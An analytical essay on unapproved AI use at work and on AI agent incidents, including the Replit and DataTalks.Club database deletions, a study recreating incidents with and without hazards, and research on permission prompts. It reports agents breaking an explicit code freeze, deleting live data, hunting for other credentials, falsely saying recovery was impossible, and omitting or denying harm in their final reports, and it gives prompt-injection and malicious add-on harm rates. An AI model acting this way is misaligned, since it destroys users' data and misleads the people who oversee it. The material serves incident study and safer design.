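Security researchers studied workarounds well before ChatGPT, when shadow IT meant things like personal flash drives. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed how much trouble a rule would cause them against how it would benefit them, and also considered what they thought it would cost or save the company. The paper concludes that people have a limited *compliance budget*, meaning that they put up with the effort of following rules up to a point and then comply less.

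For example, an employee might tolerate 30 minutes of security chores a week and already spend 25 on passwords and encryption. A five-minute check before using an AI tool fits in the remaining time, but a 20-minute form does not. The employee will skip the form, or fill it in and skip something else. Whether people follow a rule about AI can therefore depend on rules that have nothing to do with AI, and an employer might get more compliance by dropping a pointless password rule than by sending another reminder. Seventeen interviews can suggest why people break rules, but not how often they do.

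A larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), found that many employees who break security rules are also trying to be careful. It analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. But 47 said that following security rules slowed their work, and 53 said security measures had stopped them from doing a task.

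Their workarounds were often sensible responses to a bad situation. The company's filters blocked documents that employees needed, so colleagues taught one employee to have the sender disguise the file as a different type. Thirteen people described staff using each other's accounts because access took so long to arrange. One new team member waited about four months for access, and by then he was about to leave.

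Kirlappos and colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the precautions employees invent when they think the official ones are unworkable. One employee who had no encrypted flash drive copied files onto an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. The researchers give this as an example of a false sense of security, since staff may not understand the risk they are trying to manage. Similarly, an analyst might remove customers' names before pasting their complaints into an AI tool, but leave in policy numbers and medical details that identify the customers.

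Line managers often went along with workarounds because they too cared more about getting the work done than about security, and the three managers in the study had no security training. Eight participants felt that the company had ignored security problems they reported. Senior people may be no stricter about AI. *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. Employees whose boss wants speed could reasonably take that as permission to use unapproved tools.

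The people in the 2014 study all worked for one company and volunteered by answering its newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The interviewers did not ask people to confess to breaking rules, so the counts probably leave out some workarounds. The interviews are good evidence that conscientious people break security rules for ordinary reasons, but they do not show what share of all rule-breakers are conscientious.

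An employee who uses an unapproved AI tool may not be breaking any rule. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, and Emerging Europe reports that 35% of them had no AI policy and another 33% were still developing one. Where no policy exists yet, a tool could be unapproved simply because nobody has considered it. Using such a tool differs from secretly using one the employer has banned, but headlines about shadow AI rarely separate the two.

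### Different questions behind similar percentages

Many published figures are close to two-thirds, so they can appear to confirm each other. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises two large surveys, one of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn and a 2025 global study of 48,000. The news stories *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) appeared three days apart in June 2026. Verizon's figure comes from data on AI use on work devices, so it does not depend on what people are willing to admit.

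| What the figure covers | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI users who bring their own AI tools to work | 78% | Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, 2024 |
| Employees who use AI in ways that break company policy | 44% | Global study, 2025 |
| Employees who avoid revealing when they have used AI | 61% | Global study, 2025 |
| Workers who use unapproved AI tools | Two-thirds | Hale |
| Office workers who secretly use banned AI tools | 66% | Udinmwen |
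| AI users on work devices who use non-corporate accounts | 67% | Verizon |

Some employees bring their own AI tools with their employer's permission, so the 78% includes people who are doing nothing wrong. That figure is also a share of AI users, who made up 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed, so about 59% of all the workers surveyed brought their own tools. The 44% could include people who put forbidden data into an approved tool. Some of the 61% may have been hiding legitimate use, for instance because they feared that colleagues would think less of their work.

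None of these figures shows how many people shared confidential data. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a better presentation title and someone who uploads a client database have both used an unapproved tool, but only the second has put clients at risk.

Survey results also depend on the time period covered. Suppose 5% of employees use an unapproved tool in any given month. If they are the same people every month, 5% will have used one by the end of the year, but if each month's users are a fresh random 5%, 46% will have. The share of employees who report having "ever" used an unapproved tool could therefore be nine times as high for the same amount of use.

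Asking security managers whether they suspect that staff use unapproved AI can produce even higher figures, because a single user in a company of 10,000 people is enough to make "yes" the right answer. If 70% of managers say yes, the actual level of use could be almost anything, and some managers may be guessing.

Many of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. Microsoft sells AI tools for the workplace, and TechRadar tagged Udinmwen's story with the name of PagerDuty, another software company, which suggests the survey came from PagerDuty. A sponsor can make a problem look more certain than it is without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and publicising the most alarming answer. A precise percentage in a headline also hides any doubt about who answered or how they understood the question.

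Summaries of good data can still omit qualifications. Verizon's report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described this as a tripling of "unapproved" AI use to 45%. A reader of the press release would therefore count employees who regularly use their employer's own chatbot as shadow AI users.

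The figure for non-corporate accounts is a better guide to shadow AI. If 67% of those regular users went through such accounts, about 30% of all employees did. This estimate is still approximate, because some employers allow personal accounts and some people may have used them for personal tasks during breaks. It also omits anyone who photographs a document with their own phone and uploads it from there. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) adds that most organisations do not notice AI extensions in browsers and programming tools.

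### From exposed data to an actual breach

Some companies install data loss prevention software, which raises an alert when sensitive material is about to leave a device or network. Verizon analysed 858,440 such events in which the material was going to a generative AI tool. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations, which would be about 27,000 cases if the percentage refers to the same events. Shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in these data, and its share had quadrupled in a year.

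An alert shows that confidential data were at risk of exposure, not that anyone stole or misused them. Most pasted code presumably stays on a provider's servers and never reaches a competitor. Disclosure alone can be a legal harm for a company that handles medical records or other people's secrets, but for many other companies it is a risk that may never lead to a loss.

Verizon keeps these alerts separate from its count of breaches, which includes only confirmed disclosures to an unauthorised party, not just potential exposure. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Analysts record who was behind each breach and the type of action involved, such as hacking, malware, error or misuse. They then group the breaches into patterns, including system intrusion (61%), miscellaneous errors (8%) and privilege misuse (3%).

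A breach caused mainly by an employee's use of an unapproved tool would most naturally fall under errors or misuse. Such breaches therefore make up at most roughly 11% of the total, and the true share must be much lower because those categories include many mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. This limit does not cover breaches in which a hacker got in through a tool an employee had connected, since analysts would probably record those as intrusions.

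The share of breaches in the error pattern has also fallen, from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while AI use at work has risen sharply. Verizon's data therefore shows no sign of a surge in breaches caused by careless pasting. But a share can fall just because attacks have increased. Companies are also much more likely to call investigators about ransomware than about a spreadsheet pasted into a chatbot, so Verizon's breach count would miss many disclosures through shadow AI.

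Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but errors and misuse together make up only about 11%. Most of the 62% must therefore be attacks in which a person also played some part, such as an employee who clicked on a fraudulent link, so the figure is not proof that well-meaning staff are the main problem.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* is the usual source for claims that shadow AI causes breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have suffered a breach, and IBM analyses and publishes the results. The figures below come from the 2025 edition and from two accounts of the 2026 edition, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* and Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

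| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Reported an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost where shadow AI was involved | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Root cause was a malicious attack | 51% | 55% |
| Root cause was human error | 26% | 23% |
| Root cause was an IT failure | 23% | 22% |

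The question behind the 20%, printed in the 2025 edition, was "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" An organisation could answer yes even if shadow AI did not cause its breach, or if the incident and the breach were separate events. IBM covers causes in a separate question, and the answers do not fit the idea that shadow AI has become a leading cause. Human error's share of breaches fell by three percentage points while shadow AI incidents more than doubled. In 2026, at least 20% of the organisations must have reported a shadow AI incident even though the root cause of their breach was an attack or an IT failure.

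News reports often present this share of organisations as a share of incidents. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI, and IBM itself wrote in 2025 that such incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches". The two shares can differ greatly. If 100 organisations each had 50 security incidents in a year, and 43 of the organisations had one incident that involved shadow AI, then 43% of the organisations would answer yes, but less than 1% of the incidents would have involved shadow AI.

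The study offers evidence that unapproved AI use sometimes leads to harm. According to Emerging Europe, 49% of the shadow AI incidents in the 2026 edition led to data loss or compromise. That means roughly a fifth of all the breached organisations reported losing data in an incident that involved shadow AI. Emerging Europe also reports that the organisation paid a regulatory fine in about one in five of the shadow AI incidents.

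IBM's sample can't be used to tell whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in it had already suffered one. If 43% of similar organisations without a breach also had shadow AI incidents, there would be no evidence that shadow AI had raised the risk. The rise from 20% to 43% also might not mean that each user has become more dangerous. Verizon found that regular AI use tripled over roughly the same period, so incidents may have grown more slowly than use. However, the two studies cover different organisations, and IBM's sample changes every year.

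The cost figures are weaker still. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost about $400,000 more than average in 2026, but a large company with hundreds of systems probably has both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches because of its size. The same problem affects the much-quoted 2025 figure of $670,000, which compares organisations with high levels of shadow AI to those with little or none. Emerging Europe adds that Ponemon does not choose its sample at random, that it estimates costs instead of taking them from financial records, and that IBM sells some of the security products that come out well in the study.

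IBM's 2026 announcement led with attackers, who used AI in about one in four malicious breaches, or roughly 14% of all breaches. Comparing this with the 43% for shadow AI doesn't show that employees do three times as much damage, because an attacker who uses AI to steal data from an unapproved chatbot would appear in both figures, and the 43% includes organisations where shadow AI may have played only a minor part.

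Lopez's *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* describes another Ponemon study, for the security company DTEX, which separates insider incidents more carefully into malicious ones, non-malicious ones and those in which someone "outsmarted" an employee. The study puts their average annual cost at $19.5 million for organisations with at least 500 staff. That total includes malicious insiders and covers incidents of every kind, so it does not measure the cost of honest mistakes with AI.

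### Unapproved use as a sign of unmet need

Some writers think employers should worry less about the employees and more about what drives them to outside tools. Hale (2026), in *Shadow AI is actually the symptom*, blames failed workplace policies, tools and training. Greyling (2026), in *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*, treats employees' choice of tools as feedback for their employer, and Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase the risk. Kirlappos and colleagues had similarly thought that companies should study older workarounds as a starting point for rules that people can follow.

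The 2025 global study gives this view some support. Of the employees who regularly used AI for work, 70% used free public tools and only 42% used tools from their employer. But those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. These employees had a tool from their employer, and may have used a public one because it was better or because they already knew it.

Unapproved use can also benefit the employer on average. If an outside tool saves an employee 15 minutes a day compared with the approved one, and an hour of the employee's time costs £30, the tool saves £1,650 over 220 working days. If a serious leak costs £500,000, the employer still gains as long as fewer than about one user in 300 causes such a leak each year. An employer cannot tell from any of the breach studies whether its own rate is below that, because the studies do not count the people who used unapproved tools without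 trouble.

Using unapproved AI tools can be unfair to some people even when the average effect is good. The analyst who pastes 40 complaints into an unapproved AI tool gets home on time and the insurer gets its summary, but the customers whose medical details are sent outside the company gain very little and never agreed to the risk. As long as the analyst keeps quiet, the people who choose the insurer's software also don't find out that the approved assistant cannot open the files.

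## Users who give AI agents too much access

A chatbot that summarises complaints for an insurance analyst can expose customers' data, but it cannot change anything at the insurer. If the analyst connects it to a work mailbox, it becomes an agent that can also send and delete messages. Because the agent acts on its own output, a mistake can do harm even if nobody believes a wrong answer. Most agent incidents known to have done real damage involved no attacker, but the user was not always at fault. Some users gave an agent far more access than the job needed, while others gave clear orders that the agent disobeyed.

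### From an ordinary request to a loss

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a user had Cowork, an Anthropic agent, reorganise some documents. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had moved the contents of some files to its servers and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders to a new location and deleted the old ones, which destroyed the documents.

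The request was legitimate, and copying files before deleting the originals is a normal way to move them. Agents on a personal computer usually run with the user's own access, so this one could delete anything the user could. The commands did harm only because of the placeholders, which apparently neither the user nor the agent took into account. A separate backup would have saved the documents, though the user would still have lost some time.

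### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) notes that Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding and promoted the story of a manager with no coding skills who had built software with it. At first Lemkin was delighted and called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

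After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze (a ban on changes) and said he had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission. Lemkin's screenshots indicate that the agent ran a database command after a query came back empty.

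Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running the app, so a command meant for a trial version could destroy live data. SaaStr asked whether this was its own fault, since the team had never considered that the databases might be the same. A professional programmer might have checked, but Replit had sought customers who were not programmers.

Lemkin at first believed the agent's wrong answer that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and the rollback worked when he tried it. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such an answer. The lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise, the records were real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

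Many reports quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible account of its actions whether or not the account is true. In later experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Instructing the agent to observe a code freeze gave much weaker protection. When Lemkin returned to Replit, he declared another freeze and complained that the service had no way to enforce it. The agent broke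 the freeze within seconds of his complaint.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev had far more technical experience than Replit's target customers. He founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning, and he teaches Terraform, the main program involved in his accident. Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. It keeps a *state file* that lists what it manages.

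In February 2026 Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the cloud setup that ran the course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) recounts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev was also on a new laptop and had left the Terraform state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and prepared to build everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred. He had turned off permission prompts, so the agent had already started creating them when he stopped it.

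Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave the live system alone and show him a list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's list of resources now contained the live system. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything on that list. Grigorev thought the list contained only duplicates and let the command run.

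The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. It also deleted the nightly backups, because Amazon's cloud service removes those along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

On its own, the missing file had only created duplicates, though Fortune (2026) calls this small setup mistake on a new laptop the root cause. The live database would probably have survived if Grigorev had kept the projects separate, noticed the swapped file or refused the last command. He wrote that the incident was his fault and told Rootly that he did not blame Claude. He said he would never have unpacked that file and run that command by hand, because he knew exactly what they did together. He approved a command he understood without knowing what the agent had changed since he last looked.

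### How the pool changes the answer

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search for reports of agent incidents that first appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. They found 253 and checked 244 against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation. They corrected 76 records, and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was a headline saying an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

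The main analysis covers 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own action led to the harm. The researchers sorted these by the kind of evidence, and attackers appear much more often with some kinds than with others. The last two rows below are calculated from the study's yearly totals.

| Kind of incident | Total | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 | 10 |
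| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on products | 89 | 1 | 88 |
| Vendors' evaluations and reported attack campaigns | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| All incidents | 199 | 90 | 109 |

No attacker was involved in 86% of the incidents that caused harm in the wild, compared with 45% of the whole catalogue and 1% of researchers' demonstrations. Prompt injection is the largest single cause in the catalogue, with 82 incidents, but it accounts for only 2 of the 72 that caused harm in the wild. In another catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, 92 of 487 records (19%) are safety failures without an adversary, according to Wang and colleagues.

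Researchers look for weaknesses that an attacker could use, and a provider may fix one before any criminal tries it. Their demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of how much harm attacks have done, but they do give warning of future harm. Counts of real harm probably miss some successful attacks, because a user soon notices a missing database but may never notice that someone has copied a password. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the user never found out, typically because the agent had silently leaked credentials.

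The 86% also leaves out a large group of malicious people, because Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. Someone who uses an agent to defraud strangers, for example, would not appear. The figure compares accidents with attacks on agents and their users, so it cannot show whether good-faith users cause more harm than people who use AI to harm others.

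Language models assigned most of the labels, but the finding that most incidents had no attacker seems fairly robust to labelling errors. One researcher checked 30 random incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and cause. Another model labelled the 72 real-world cases without seeing the first set of labels and disagreed about whether there was an attacker in six of them. Even if all six were attacks, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have no attacker.

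Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about one a month to nearly eight. Attacks rose only from 50 to 59. Greater use of agents probably explains part of the increase. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. Neither figure measures how many tasks people give agents, so the change in risk per task is unknown. Vendors' reports on their own evaluations may also have added to the rise, since they account for up to 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker.

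### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

News reports often name a cause without testing it. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI that recreates an incident offline with synthetic data. It also builds a control, a second version that lacks only the hazard the report blames. Researchers run a model in both versions and calculate:

effect of the hazard = Pr[harm | hazard] − Pr[harm | no hazard]

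Each term is the probability of harm in one version. Comparing the versions is fairer than comparing real users with and without the hazard, because people who share one database between testing and live use, for example, may also be less experienced and make other mistakes. The experiment changes only the hazard, so a large difference in harm must come from the hazard or from chance.

In the version based on the Replit case, a user reports a broken search function in a demonstration app. According to the project's notes, testing and the live site share a database, and the tests begin by recreating the table of executives. An agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 live records. A program inspects the database, so the result does not depend on the agent's account. The models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the shared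 database and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

This supports the claim that a shared database is dangerous, but it does not fully reproduce what happened to Lemkin, whose screenshots show a database update command rather than a test run. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, deleted nothing in 60 repeated sessions, so the hazard does not affect every agent.

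The full study contains 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. Differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates and differences between the models only 2%, so the situation in which someone put an agent mattered far more than which of these five models they chose.

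Every incident session contained a known hazard, so these percentages do not mean that agents ruin a fifth or a third of ordinary tasks. Nobody has measured how common such hazards are, but if one real task in 1,000 contained one, the same rates would produce roughly two or three losses per 10,000 tasks.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the rebuilds, but the five current models did so in only 57 of the 108, or 53%. The other reproductions came from older or weaker models, or after the researchers had changed the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more turns. Current models may therefore no longer make some of the reported mistakes.

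A newer sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on a subset of 63 rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same rebuilds. Another 30 rebuilds were excluded because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and 15 more because of a setup error. The result suggests some progress, but it does not show how the model would have done on the full set.

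Wang and colleagues emphasise that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for every one of the five models. The picture changes when the comparison includes other kinds of attack:

| Share of sessions with harm | No attacker | Prompt injection | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% |
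| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% |

For three of the five models, attacks overall caused slightly or clearly more harm than accidents. The main reason is malicious add-ons, which caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. A user installs an add-on in good faith, and the agent follows the setup steps as the add-on's author intended. These cases require both an attacker and a well-meaning user who gave the add-on access.

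The simulations may also overstate or understate the danger of real products. When the researchers ran ten of the deletion rebuilds in two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both products destroyed the documents in every run of the iCloud rebuild but did no harm in the other nine. A second model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, and its results matched the originals on whether the harm recurred in only six. Public reports often leave out the conversation before the command that caused the harm, so each builder has to fill in some details. The gap between incidents and controls is convincing across the whole collection, but a single rebuild is weak evidence about the event it is based on.

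### What the user did wrong

Wang and colleagues' catalogue labels each case by the agent's action rather than the user's conduct. In the 72 cases of real harm, the most common labels were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step without a confirmation or limit (21). When two causes fitted, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so they would record the deletion of the wrong database as "wrong target" even if the user's request had been very unclear. The labels therefore don't measure how often users erred, but individual cases show several ways users contribute.

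Some users give agents instructions that a person would probably ask them to clarify. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent deleted branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. People often make requests this vague to colleagues, but the vagueness matters much more when the listener can delete things immediately.

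Even a precise request can lead an agent into a hazard. Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one detail at a time and let the same model choose again. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to finish, cut the harm by at least half. In 53 sessions, the cause was that the agent had never seen the hazard, and some sessions had both causes. The user's wording often contributed to the harm, but a user who did not know about the hazard had no reason to word the request differently.

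Without a backup, a deletion that would have been an inconvenience can become a permanent loss. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were at least partly unrecoverable, and 23% involved total loss. Having a backup is not always enough. Grigorev had nightly backups but wrongly assumed that they would still exist if the database was deleted. A full restoration test might have revealed the problem, but he had not run one.

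Users who gave a clear rule that the agent broke are harder to fault. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow the user's explicit instructions. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28, including some of the same reports, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model because the software shortens long sessions to save space. Wang and colleagues describe a user who had told an assistant called OpenClaw only to suggest deletions. The assistant lost that instruction when it shortened a long session, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

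Lemkin belongs in this group too, at least with regard to the freeze. If these users made a mistake, it was treating an instruction as if it made an action impossible. The mistake is easy to make because agents follow most instructions, and the user may see no sign that an earlier one has disappeared. Zhong and colleagues list the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports, and the program around the model, which carries out its commands and asks for permission, in 218. That program may, for example, block one deletion command but allow another that does the same thing.

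### Access that nobody deliberately chose

*Least privilege* is an old rule in computer security that a person or program should have only the access the job requires. Few organisations manage this even without AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more access than they needed. Most of the excess goes unused, so people rarely notice it.

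Unnecessary access can be dangerous because agents look for ways to finish a task. The same paper cites a test of 11 models across 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. A human employee with an unnecessary key to the server room may never think of using it, but an agent that runs into an obstacle may try every key it can find. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent failed to log in to a service and searched through files for other credentials.

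Some excess access comes from the design of the product. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI models. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official connector offered more than 90 tools, some of them high-risk, and that most programs using such connectors gave people no easy way to select a safe subset. After a user agrees to a connection, the connector's operator can also add a tool that deletes whole projects, and most agents will gain access to it without the user's approval or knowledge.

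Grigorev, by contrast, made a choice, and it was a bad one even on modest assumptions. Sharing one setup saved him at most $120 a year. If it added just a 1% yearly chance of losing the live system, it was worth doing only if such a loss would cost less than $12,000. Two and a half years of students' work was probably worth more than that, but only the saving appeared on his monthly bills.

### Approving without reading

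A permission prompt is supposed to let the user stop a dangerous command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. The high rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

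Anthropic tested attention more directly by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have read less carefully than people would at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. Even so, the drop during long sessions fits earlier research on people who monitor reliable machines.

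Even careful users may approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others. Knowing about these problems evidently did not make them cautious, although heavy users may hear about more problems and face more approval prompts. The survey recruited volunteers, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

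People may also become less strict with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents submitted to public projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code by human authors fell over the same period. Reviewers may partly have learned which agents deserved trust. Better agents are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

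Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about certain command-line commands. Studying how carefully people read prompts misses the larger problem for these users, who may not see a prompt at all.

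Reading every prompt would not prevent all the losses either. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a program from its source code, a routine step. A malicious component in the project could read the user's passwords and change the computer's settings during the build, but the prompt would show only an ordinary build command. Similarly, an agent in the rebuilt Replit case might ask to run the project's tests, and a conscientious user would probably approve because tests are a way to check the agent's work.

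## Whether the user is the right place to put the blame

When a user lets an agent run a project's tests and the tests wipe a live database, the user has done what most careful programmers would do. Calling the user the source of the failure may confuse the last step before the loss with its cause. Someone else connected the tests to live data, and the next person to run them could have had the same accident. More incident data would not easily answer this objection, because the dispute is over whether users are the right people to blame, not over what they did.

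### Active failures and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason (2000) argued in *Human error* that nearly all accidents combine two kinds of fault. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules. *Latent conditions* come from decisions by designers, builders, writers of procedures and senior managers, and can go unnoticed for years. They can make errors more likely, as understaffing does, or leave a lasting gap in the defences, as an unreliable alarm does.

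Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in several slices line up. Suppose four independent layers of defence each fail one time in ten. A hazard then gets through all four one time in 10,000. If a manager removes one layer to save money, a hazard gets through one time in 1,000, even though the person at the end of the chain is as careful as before.

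In the London diabetes case, saving the wrong file was the active failure. The latent conditions plausibly included a tool that could invent a hospital in "Health City" and a record system that accepted the uncorrected draft. Reason thinks this kind of analysis is fairer and more useful than blaming individuals. The same circumstances can provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved", and an organisation can find and fix a latent condition before anyone gets hurt. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance, which he considers similar to medical work, were blameless.

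However, every organisation has latent conditions, including those that never have an accident, so finding one after an accident does not show that it contributed to it. The rebuilt Replit case is better evidence than most investigations can offer, because it compared the same task with and without the shared database.

Reason's account also has no obvious stopping point, because if circumstances excuse the user, they may excuse everyone else too. The designer who connected the tests to live data may have had a deadline, and the manager who set the deadline may have been under pressure from investors.

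### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect a machine's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* forms when a person takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had limited control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times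 headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error".

Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped giving the stall warning. When the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft.

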